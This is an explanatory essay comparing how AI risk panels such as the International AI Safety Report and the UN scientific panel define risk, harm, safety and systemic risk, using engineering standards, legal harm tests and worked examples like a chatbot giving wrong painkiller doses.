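# How expert panels on AI risk define risk, harm, safety, systemic risk and frontier AI

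## What AI risk panels do, and which words they must agree on

Since 2023, governments and international organisations have asked groups of experts to assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and publish a joint account. The experts come from engineering, law, ethics, the social sciences and AI research, and they do not all mean the same thing by "risk", "harm" or "safety". The clearest example is "systemic risk". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for risks that result from the widespread use of AI across society, and warns that the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report's discussion of systemic risks covers the effects of AI on labour markets and human autonomy, and is therefore not a list of what the Act requires companies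 to control.

A mixed-discipline panel is a group of experts from several fields who must produce one joint assessment. The panel needs wording that a lawyer and a machine-learning researcher will both accept, but each usually arrives with a definition that works well enough in their own field. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, attributes much of the variety to purpose. People define AI to build it, to study its effects on the world, or to regulate it, and a definition that works for one purpose may work badly for another.

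### The panels

Four bodies come up repeatedly in disputes over these words. The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments asked for shared evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and a writing team of over 30 people has full discretion over the text. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, as do civil society groups, senior advisers, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the safety engineer John McDermid and the sociologist Alondra Nelson.

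The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the members were chosen through an open call that drew over 2,600 applications, and their backgrounds range from technical work on AI to policy and ethics. They elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs and serve for three years, independently of any government or company, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel published its first findings in July 2026, and its next annual report is planned for a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

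The drafting groups of the EU Code of Practice had the more practical task of writing the voluntary 2025 code that providers of general-purpose models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts led the work, and close to 1,000 stakeholders took part, including AI companies, academics and civil society organisations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy states, convenes an expert group on AI incidents. Much of the group's work is defining terms, because governments can only report and compare incidents once they agree on what an incident is.

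Besides Bengio, at least three members of the UN panel (Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran) also worked on the 2026 Safety Report as advisers, and Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, is listed as a contributor to it. Differences in personnel therefore explain only part of the difference in wording between the two reports, since some of the same people worked on both under different instructions.

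Other panels have less freedom to choose their definitions. The European Commission has appointed a 60-member Scientific Panel with expertise in engineering, technical auditing and societal impact to help enforce the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. One of its subjects is systemic risk, which the legislature has already defined for the panel's purposes.

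### From mandate to report

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, works in five stages. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* page lists them as a request for advice, scoping, knowledge-gathering, drafting and feedback, and delivery. A panel on AI risk follows much the same course, with more specific middle stages. It receives a mandate, writes a scope statement that fixes which systems and risks it will consider, lists the risks, assesses or ranks them, and publishes a report. Terms get defined at every step, and not always by the experts. The ethics group's secretariat handles the scoping with colleagues, so officials help word the question before the ethicists start to answer it.

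The mandate is the step a panel influences least. General Assembly resolution 79/325 confines the UN panel to the "non-military domain", so the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons. The restriction also excludes only part of some risks. The panel treats malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate, but lists the same misuse by non-state actors among the questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. If a state weapons programme and a terrorist cell used the same AI model for the same purpose, only the terrorist cell's use would clearly fall within the panel's mandate.

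The experts begin to make their own choices in the scope statement. Bengio and colleagues limit the 2026 Safety Report to general-purpose AI and to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition. They count AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because users can adapt such models to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. Their glossary, however, describes AI-enabled biological and chemical tools as specialised models. A panel that took "specialised" to exclude "general-purpose" would need another reason to consider how such tools might contribute to a biological weapon. The United Nations panel also focuses mainly on general-purpose systems, but it considers task-specific AI as well.

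Panels then list the risks, using definitions to sort them. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, under malfunctions. This is reasonable given their definition of a malfunction as any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, but it would look odd to someone who thinks of a malfunction as a broken part. The UN panel arranges its findings by area of life, with headings for economic implications, for human rights and democracy, and for culture, autonomy and child safety. The same conduct can therefore appear under very different headings. For example, the Safety Report groups sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown with scams, fraud and blackmail, as criminal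 use of AI-generated content. The UN panel gives largely the same conduct, which it calls "deepfake-enabled sexual violence", as an example of harm to human rights that falls disproportionately on women and children. The choice of heading probably affects which members draft the passage and what kind of evidence they look for.

To assess risk, a panel must first define it. Bengio and colleagues use the standard definition, the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. They also define "marginal risk", the amount by which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Choosing one measure over the other can reverse a panel's conclusion. For example, a chatbot that explains how to write a phishing email may have a high total risk but a marginal risk close to zero if ten older chatbots explain it equally well. Both measures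 are hard to calculate at present because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks. Panels therefore have to rely on judgement, so it matters whose judgement counts and how sure a panel must be.

The two reports settle their content differently. The Safety Report's writers consider reviewers' comments and incorporate them where they think it appropriate. The UN panel works by broad consensus, with no member expected to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific agreement before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). For harms that researchers infer from trends rather than ones already documented, this rule seems to have affected how firmly the panel stated them more than whether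 it mentioned them. The panel still wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In September 2026, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

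Neither the UN panel nor the Safety Report prescribes policy, but legislators may use their terms in statutes, where definitions determine whom the law covers. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* identifies two dangers. The first is that a judge may not understand "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose AI of the day, as the experts did, because courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning. The second is that a definition can become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the initial threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the threshold, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade.

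### From hazard to risk

Much of the disagreement over these terms is about one chain of ideas. For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to take, and the chatbot gives a dose that is too high.

The wrong answer is a hazard, something that could cause harm. Such errors are to be expected because language models learn patterns in text and, as the United Nations panel notes, producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text. Some engineers would instead call the model's tendency to make these errors the hazard. Bengio and colleagues reserve the word for events and activities, and call a property that makes harm more likely a "risk factor".

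A hazard hurts nobody until it reaches someone. Exposure is the link between the two: a person reads the answer, believes it and is in a position to act on it. The UN panel cites an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations concern health or wellness, and over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, so potential exposure is very wide. It also depends on the setting. When a clinician uses the same model to draft notes, she can correct a mistake before it touches a patient. (On a mixed panel "exposure" is itself a trap. Bengio and colleagues define "AI exposure" as the degree to which AI could affect an occupation, which is the labour economist's sense.)

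Harm is the loss or wrong that someone then suffers, here perhaps liver damage. Risk looks at the whole chain in advance and combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. With invented figures, let a chatbot answer a million questions about medicines in a month and get one in a thousand dangerously wrong. That makes 1,000 wrong answers. If one user in ten acts on the answer without checking, 100 people take a wrong dose, and if one in twenty of those suffers an injury, the expected toll is

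1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 5 injuries a month.

A full estimate would also weight each injury by its severity. The arithmetic helps by separating the points where someone could intervene. A better model lowers the rate of wrong answers, and a reminder to ask a pharmacist lowers the share of people who act on them.

It also shows how much the number of cases depends on what a panel counts as harm, even when nobody disputes the measurements. A panel that counts only physical injuries has five cases. One that also counts the danger and worry of having taken a wrong dose has up to 100, and one that holds that a company wrongs people whenever its product misleads them about their health has 1,000. The total also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. The UN panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern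 Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment. The average error rate over all users can be low while one group of patients faces a far higher rate.

For this reason "harm" is the word on which a panel most needs agreement, but it is easy to leave undefined. Bengio and colleagues define hazard, risk and safety in terms of harm, yet their glossary has no entry for harm. They define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. Systemic risks, the third category in their list, do not obviously come under either, so a chatbot that nobody misuses and that works as intended could count as safe even if it helped to put thousands of people out of work. An omission like this may matter little in a report that treats each risk separately, but it becomes serious when a panel has to say which risks are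 most important.

People fill in the missing definition differently depending on their training. Four groups meet on these panels: engineers and risk analysts, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists, and alignment researchers, who study how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. The groups only tend to use words differently, and many people belong to more than one. For example, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher in the Safety Report's writing group, has co-written a paper on AI agents that addresses both alignment and governance. There is some evidence for these tendencies. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites a study by Krafft and colleagues in which AI researchers tended to define AI by its technical function, and policymakers by its likeness to human performance. That study covered only the word "AI" and two professions, so it supports the division into four groups indirectly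 at best.

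## Engineers and risk analysts: risk as the probability and severity of a loss

The Safety Report's glossary doesn't define harm, but engineers bring a definition to a panel from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51. Two international standards bodies publish the guide for committees that write technical standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and it defines risk the same way Bengio and colleagues do.

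The case for defining words this tightly is that every option carries some risk, as Kaplan and Garrick argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), so people need a way to weigh one risk against another. A health service that bans chatbots from its clinics, for example, avoids their errors but may leave patients waiting longer for advice. Numbers also help experts find where they disagree. If one expert calls a risk serious and another calls it minor, they may differ about how often the model errs, how many people act on its errors or how bad an overdose is, and they can measure at least the first two.

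*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) was a talk to a society whose own committee had tried for four years to define "risk" and given up. Kaplan offered two half-serious theorems about such disagreements. The first is that half the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings. The second is that the other half come from people using different words with the same meaning.

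### Three questions instead of one number

Kaplan and Garrick, consultants who drew many of their examples from nuclear power, broke the question "What is the risk?" into three. What can happen? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each set of answers is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the resulting damage *x*, and the risk is the complete list:

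R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

In their terms, a hazard is the same list without the probabilities. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than in an ocean liner. According to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the nuclear industry and its American regulator use the triplet as a working definition of risk.

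Engineers often reduce the list to a single figure, the expected loss. They multiply each scenario's probability by its damage and add up the results:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ = Σ pᵢxᵢ

TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* presents this version beside the triplet and notes that the result is often in euros per year. Having a common unit makes risks easy to compare. Kaplan and Garrick thought this version misleading because it equates a likely small loss with an unlikely huge one.

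The five injuries a month estimated for the painkiller chatbot are an expected loss. Suppose a group of hospitals also runs an automated dosing system, and each month a bad update has a 1 in 2,000 chance of injuring 10,000 patients. The expected loss is again 10,000 × 1/2,000 = 5 injuries a month. After a year the chatbot will probably have injured about 60 people, but there is a more than 99% chance that the dosing system will have injured nobody. An investigator who relied only on incident reports would then think the dosing system was harmless.

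Kaplan and Garrick's solution was to draw risk as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. The chatbot's curve starts near certainty at one injury a month and falls almost to zero by 100 injuries. The dosing system's curve stays flat at 1 in 2,000 up to 10,000 injuries.

The sum also does not show the exchange rate an analyst has to set to add deaths to lost property, or who bears the loss. Nor does it show how well anyone knows the probabilities, because a guess of 1 in 2,000 and a thoroughly tested 1 in 2,000 give the same product. To show this uncertainty, Kaplan and Garrick moved from one curve to a family of curves, each drawn at a stated level of confidence. The reader can then see, for example, that the analyst is 90% confident that damage of a certain size will occur no more than once in a thousand years. Kaplan and Garrick accepted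 that an analyst can reduce these curves to one number, but warned that doing so loses a great deal of information.

### What counts as harm, and to whom

The definition of harm in ISO/IEC Guide 51 has widened over time. The first edition covered physical injury and damage to health or property. The 1999 edition, which Electropedia's *harm* (2013) reproduces, added damage to the environment, and the 2014 edition dropped the word "physical". That makes it easier to count psychological injury as harm, but a wrong that causes no injury or damage is still excluded. For the painkiller chatbot, the harms are the five injuries and perhaps some cases of worry bad enough to damage health. A job applicant's rejection by a biased model is a harm only if it damages the applicant's health or property.

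The guide defines safety in less technical terms than risk, as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where what is tolerable depends on "the current values of society". Engineers can estimate the risk, but they can't find out what society tolerates by measuring the product. The guide also advises drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives, because readers may take them as a promise that there is no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", and a committee that followed this advice strictly would have difficulty using the phrase "AI safety".

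Computer scientists disagree on whether safety includes protection from deliberate attack. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, limit AI safety to unintended harm and assign attacks on a system to security. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but an attacker who can alter the message can also recompute the checksum. Stopping the attacker takes a secret key, which is a different tool and usually a different expert's job. This division of work is sensible, but it fits the Safety Report badly because malicious use is one of the report's three categories of risk. It also fits Guide 51 imperfectly, because designers following the guide should consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and once criminals have started to use chatbots for fraud, further fraud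 is surely foreseeable.

The other main standard, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", with no mention of harm. The effect can be good or bad. For example, a project can depart from its plan by finishing early or late. The standard is meant for any organisation, whether a bank, a charity or a port. These have little in common except that each has objectives it may not meet, so it makes sense to define risk by objectives if the aim is to help managers.

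Defining risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, as ISO 31000 does, can leave out harm to people outside the organisation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American machine-learning model that helped decide which high-risk patients would receive extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because of structural inequalities, less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. If the organisation's objective had been to predict costs accurately, it could have fully met that objective while sick people went without help. On a strict reading of ISO 31000, there would then have been little risk until patients sued or the press began to investigate.

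Defenders of the standard can answer that ISO counts anyone a decision may affect as a "stakeholder", and that an organisation can make avoiding harm one of its objectives. But whether outsiders are protected then depends on whether the organisation has chosen that objective. This is one reason the definition fits poorly with the EU's AI Act, which defines risk in terms of harm. On a panel, a company's risk officer and a public-health researcher could both agree that "the risk is low" and mean quite different things.

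The two standards' definitions also appear together in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), which takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000 and defines a hazard, much as Guide 51 does, as a potential source of harm. When a catastrophe means several million deaths, it hardly matters whose objectives are used to define risk. Chin distinguishes risks that stay mostly with the people directly involved from those that spill over to third parties, but puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in the first class. That seems hard to justify, since most victims of a biological weapon would presumably be third parties.

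The ISO definition may change. In January 2026, ISO was considering a committee draft of a new edition, and the committee responsible also has a group on societal risk management.

### When every part works

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S using the "Autopilot" feature failed to brake for a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports that American investigators found the car's control system "was not designed to, and could not," identify the lorry. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. By that definition the car's automation was reliable, because its specification did not include detecting a vehicle that crossed its path.

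The investigators also blamed errors by both drivers, and a design that let Brown rely too much on the system and stop watching the road for long periods, despite the manufacturer's warnings. The limited vision system was therefore only one of several causes of his death. Dobbe himself calls it "faulty", as most people would, but the word suggests that the remedy is a better camera. The remedy might equally be to stop the car from driving itself on roads with crossing traffic.

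System safety is the branch of engineering that studies accidents like this one. Nancy Leveson, its best-known figure, holds that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The crash shows why it is not sufficient. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) uses weather forecasts in aviation to show that it is not necessary. AI models sometimes get the weather wrong, but airlines that use them can still fly safely because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

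Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. She defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that, together with worst-case surrounding conditions, will lead to a loss. Her method of hazard analysis, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that people want to prevent. The analyst works back to the hazardous states, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for control actions that could cause those states. A controller can do the wrong thing, fail to act, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. To avoid these errors, it needs a goal, some means of acting, information about what is happening, and an accurate model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen because the model does not match the process.

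Applying the method to the painkiller chatbot reveals a danger that an accuracy test would miss. Suppose the chatbot gives a small woman with liver disease the correct maximum dose for a healthy adult. The answer agrees with the textbook but may still injure her, because the chatbot had no information about her body. Reducing the model's errors would not prevent this, but an engineer could add a constraint that the system must not state a dose until the user has answered questions about weight, age and illness.

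System safety also allows a wider range of harms than Guide 51, because analysts decide which losses to include. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after using a risk classification system. Many fell into heavy debt and sold their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers should have included the effect of a false accusation on a family in their model of the process. They could then have treated a false accusation as a hazard, much as an aircraft designer treats loss of lift.

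On these grounds Dobbe objected to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, of January 2025, which defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs and described a system as models plus components such as interfaces and filters, without the user. The 2026 edition's definition refers to harm through misuse or malfunction, so it is less tied to outputs, but it still would not cover the woman with liver disease unless a correct answer counted as a malfunction. Kroll and colleagues similarly object that developers test models for fairness, robustness or alignment and then treat the scores as evidence of safety, when these are properties of one component. Boeing made the same kind of inference when it told regulators that a 737 MAX subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, the pilots did not know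 this, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Kroll and colleagues also criticise the common practice of multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components to get the probability of an accident. If a chatbot's filter misses one dangerous answer in 100 and a human reviewer also misses one in 100, multiplying gives one in 10,000, which is correct only if the two fail independently. If the reviewer trusts the filter and approves whatever it lets through, the true figure is close to one in 100. The manufacturer also often supplies the component figures, which assume proper maintenance.

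System safety can also make new models hard to assess. Kroll and colleagues define an AI system to include incentives, procurement and political-economic forces. A panel that took this definition literally could say very little about a new model until it knew where people would use it, but governments often want an answer when the model comes out. Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron is stronger than his argument supports. If safety belongs to the whole system, a general-purpose model is neither safe nor unsafe until someone puts it to use, and a hospital can still build a safe system around one. His more modest advice, that simpler models may be better for safety-critical work, is easier to defend.

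### Hazards with no track record

Many people object that none of this mathematics applies to the newest AI hazards. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many past fires, but no comparable record exists of AI systems escaping human control or helping to make a pandemic virus. The 2025 Safety Report acknowledged, in a passage that Dobbe quotes, that the best available methods for AI do not provide the quantitative risk estimates found in other safety-critical fields.

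Much current work on AI risk therefore leaves out the probabilities. Chin, who observes that AI researchers put less emphasis on making risk models quantitative, maps step-by-step pathways instead. In one pathway, the hazard is a model with weapons-related capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. AI companies likewise test for dangerous capabilities as early signs of risk. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, scenarios and consequences without probabilities are a list of hazards, and the risk still has to be worked out. A panel can call one risk "small" or "bigger than" another, as a Hoover Institution paper on risk analysis describes, but its members may each have a different size in mind.

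Kaplan and Garrick answered the same objection from critics of nuclear power. They distinguish frequency, which is counted from repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of confidence and can apply to something that has never happened. To define the scale, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident of the win as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. On this view, a shortage of data is the reason to use probability. To cover scenarios that nobody has thought of, they add "other" to the end of the list and estimate its probability partly from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet. They also point out that every option carries unknown risks, including the decision not to build.

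The reply is sound, but how much a clean record proves depends on its length. Suppose an AI agent completes 100 trials without a serious incident. If the true rate were one in ten, a clean run would occur about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9¹⁰⁰), so the analyst can rule that rate out. If the rate were one in a thousand, a clean run would occur about 90% of the time, and if it were one in a million, almost always. The trials therefore hardly help her choose between the last two rates. That difference is enormous when the incident is a catastrophe, and her estimate within that range will rest mostly on what she believed before the trials. Kaplan made the same point about toxicology, where a researcher who finds a hundred mice healthy can rule out a high rate of illness but still can't tell how low the rate is. AI developers also keep replacing their models, so some of the record concerns systems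 no longer in use.

Kaplan and Garrick held that risk depends on what the observer knows, but that two rational people with identical evidence must assess it the same way. In their example, a man in Los Angeles who did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said that reaching inside carried no risk. Panel members from different fields rarely start with the same knowledge. An engineer may begin with the failure rates of earlier software, and an alignment researcher with arguments about how more capable systems will pursue their goals. Stating probabilities would show how much they disagree but would not resolve the disagreement.

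System-safety engineers instead try to manage risk without estimating its probability. Leveson doubts that probabilistic analysis is always the best way to understand or communicate risk. If a hospital's dosing system must never release an unusually large dose without a pharmacist's approval, engineers can build and test that barrier without knowing how often the model makes mistakes. The approach works best where someone can name the hazard and control the system, and neither may be true of a model that anyone can download. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about disasters "from AI" or from hypothetical future inventions, because such questions draw attention away from systems already in use. A panel whose mandate includes those disasters cannot set the questions aside. And if it has money for only one of two barriers, it still needs some idea of which accident is more likely.

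## Lawyers: harm as injury to a protected interest

A hospital can use an estimate of five injuries a month to decide how much to spend on preventing overdoses, but the estimate can't settle a lawsuit by one injured patient. The judge has to decide who owed her a duty, whether the law protects what she lost, whether the chatbot's answer caused the loss, and what counts as proof. Lawyers want a definition of harm to settle as many of these questions as possible in advance, because companies need to know what the law treats as harm to know what they must prevent.

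Vague definitions are also bad for victims. Writing for two American advocacy groups, Williams and Winters (2025) argue in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* that legislators should name the technology, setting or harm they mean to address. Otherwise companies write their own rules, and the people they hurt often have no adequate way to hold anyone responsible. Their proposals include a crime of making or distributing sexual deepfakes without consent, a duty to test automated decision systems for bias before selling them, and a ban on chatbots that conduct therapy. Each specifies what a particular group must or must not do, which a general duty to "reduce AI risk" would not.

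### What the AI Act protects

The AI Act's general definition of risk is one most engineers would accept. Article 3(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. The Act defines systemic risk separately. The EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety, quoted in the EU railway agency (ERA) glossary entry *Risk*, has almost the same wording. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, also defined "significant risk", which covered how long the effects last and whether they fall on a particular group of people. The final Act's definitions do not include that term.

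The Act does not define harm, although the Commission had reported that stakeholders thought a definition was important. Readers have to infer the meaning from the interests the Act protects, which are chiefly health, safety and fundamental rights. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes the Act as a hybrid of two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights. Product safety law has long dealt with injuries, while fundamental rights law deals with wrongs, such as discrimination, that may leave no injury.

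The Act's definition of a "serious incident" sets different thresholds for damage and for breaches of fundamental rights obligations. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards bodies, reproduces the definition with small changes. Damage to health, property or the environment counts only if it is serious, while a breach of an obligation meant to protect fundamental rights counts without proof of any damage.

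A lawyer might want this definition because it covers harm without measurable damage. Suppose a hospital's chatbot passes a patient's questions about HIV medicine to an advertiser, who never uses them. She loses no money, her health is no worse, and she may never find out. But a right to privacy gives her a say in who knows about her health, and the hospital has taken that away. If the law required measurable damage, she would also be unprotected when the damage came years later or could not be traced. Similarly, an employer whose software rejects women who apply denies all of them equal treatment, including those who would have failed the interview.

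A negligence claim, by contrast, requires proof of significant harm (Richens, Beard and Thompson, *Counterfactual harm*, 2022). A regulator might therefore penalise the hospital for the disclosure even if the patient's negligence claim failed.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose *Harm to Others* Richens and colleagues cite, defined harm in the broad sense as a setback to a person's interests. People have an interest in whatever they stand to gain or lose by. To decide what the criminal law may forbid, he narrowed harm to setbacks that are also wrongs, where someone violates another person's right without justification or excuse. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but nobody has violated his rights. In the HIV case, the disclosure harmed the patient if she has an interest in privacy itself. If her only interests are her health and her money, it wronged her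 without harming her. The answer depends on which interests are protected, and under a statute the legislature decides that.

### Worse off than without the act

The usual test of whether an act set someone back is counterfactual. It asks whether the person would have been better off if the act had not happened. Richens and colleagues turned this test into a formula, which in its simplest form is:

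harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

Here U(actual) is how well off the person is, and U(default) is how well off she would have been if the agent had taken some default action instead. The "max" means that a case counts as harm only if the default would have been better for her. Cases where it would have been worse count separately, as benefits.

They illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment, so the two have identical outcome statistics. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while treatment 2 kills 20 people, 10 of whom would have recovered without it. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm of treatment 2 is therefore 0.1 lives per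 patient.

This affects what a claimant can prove. Suppose the family of someone who died after treatment 2 sues. The figures imply a 50% chance that the patient would have lived without it. English and American civil courts generally ask whether the act more likely than not caused the loss. A court that looked only at these statistics would have to reject all 20 families' claims, even though the treatment caused the death in ten of the cases. An engineer's accurate error rates may therefore not be the evidence a lawyer needs. Richens and colleagues explain that working out what would have happened to a patient requires a causal model of how the treatment works, as well as outcome data.

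### The baseline

The test also needs a baseline, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about which baseline to use. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than humans do but sometimes misses an operable tumour. A patient dies after such a miss, and the family and the hospital disagree about whether the system harmed the patient.

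Suppose, using invented figures, that among 1,000 patients with operable tumours the software misses 20, radiologists would miss 50, and every miss is fatal. Radiologists would have caught 15 of the software's 20 misses, and the patient who died was one of those 15. Survival has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0.

In Richens and colleagues' formula, the family would choose a radiologist's reading as the default. The patient would then have lived, so the harm is 1 − 0 = 1. The hospital would choose the software as the default, since using it is the best available policy. The default action is then the same as the actual one, so the harm is 0 − 0 = 0.

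Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and a different act would have led to a better outcome. The family would set the level at survival, so the patient's death would count as harm. The hospital would argue that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under its policy, which for this patient meant death. On that view, the patient did not fall below the default.

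Neither method can settle which side is right. Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general rule for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as a strength. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever asks the question, but their examples suggest that it often follows from a duty. In one, a patient with the disease described above dies untreated. If a doctor ignored guidelines that required treatment 1, the default is that treatment, which would have cured 60% of the patients who die without it, so the doctor's expected harm is 0.6 lives. If a passer-by with no duty of care decided not to treat the patient, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero.

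A law that imposes a duty supplies a baseline for judging harm, and this is probably the lawyer's most useful contribution to a mixed-discipline panel. Experts who argue about whether an AI system "harmed" people may disagree about what those people were entitled to expect. The Safety Report's notion of marginal risk also depends on a baseline, since it compares a new model with existing technologies.

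The verdict can also depend on which options are considered. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. It is designed to allow its driver, Bob, ten seconds to respond to a warning, so instead of alerting him it steers into a safety fence and injures him. Bob would have been hurt much worse if the car had done nothing, so if that was the only alternative, the manufacturer can argue that the car was justified in harming him. But Bob says that with a warning he could have steered clear. If he is right, and a warning counts as one of the options, that defence fails. It makes sense for the law to specify which options a manufacturer must consider, especially as the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland have recommended making manufacturers, rather than drivers, responsible when self-driving cars crash.

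The simple test fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm. If a biased hiring model rejects a woman whom a prejudiced manager would have rejected the next day, then by this test the model did not make her worse off. Both teams avoid this conclusion by asking what would have happened if the model had accepted her and the manager had still done nothing.

They disagree about how freely an analyst may do this. Richens and colleagues object that Beckers and colleagues' definition counts too much as harm. In their counterexample, an officer does not rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy marksman then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second marksman would have shot the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' definition allows the analyst to hold fixed that the second marksman did not fire, and so implies that the officer harmed the soldier, who would have died either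 way. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' method lets analysts choose which causal paths to count, and so tailor the result. Both objections seem fair. A court would have to make a similar choice, but it would also have to give reasons.

### Why lawyers resist adding up rights

By expected value, the hospital should use the software. It saves 45 patients whom radiologists would have lost and loses 15 whom they would have saved, a net gain of 30 lives. Many lawyers would agree with the decision but still object to subtracting the 15 deaths from the 45 lives saved, because the 15 who died got none of the benefit and the survivors can't give up the dead patients' claims.

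Richens and colleagues show that an agent that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal benefit. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty, λ times the harm, from the utility. They applied this method to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a zero dose as the default. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They also found that a lower dose could cut the harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

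This helps doctors, but a large enough benefit still outweighs the harm, whatever finite value λ takes. Under European human rights law, a restriction on most rights must instead have a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, can't be restricted at all. Lawyers do weigh most rights, including privacy, against other aims. Their objection is partly to who does the weighing, not to weighing as such. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that decisions about which infringements of fundamental rights are acceptable may be made only in law, not in a technical standard.

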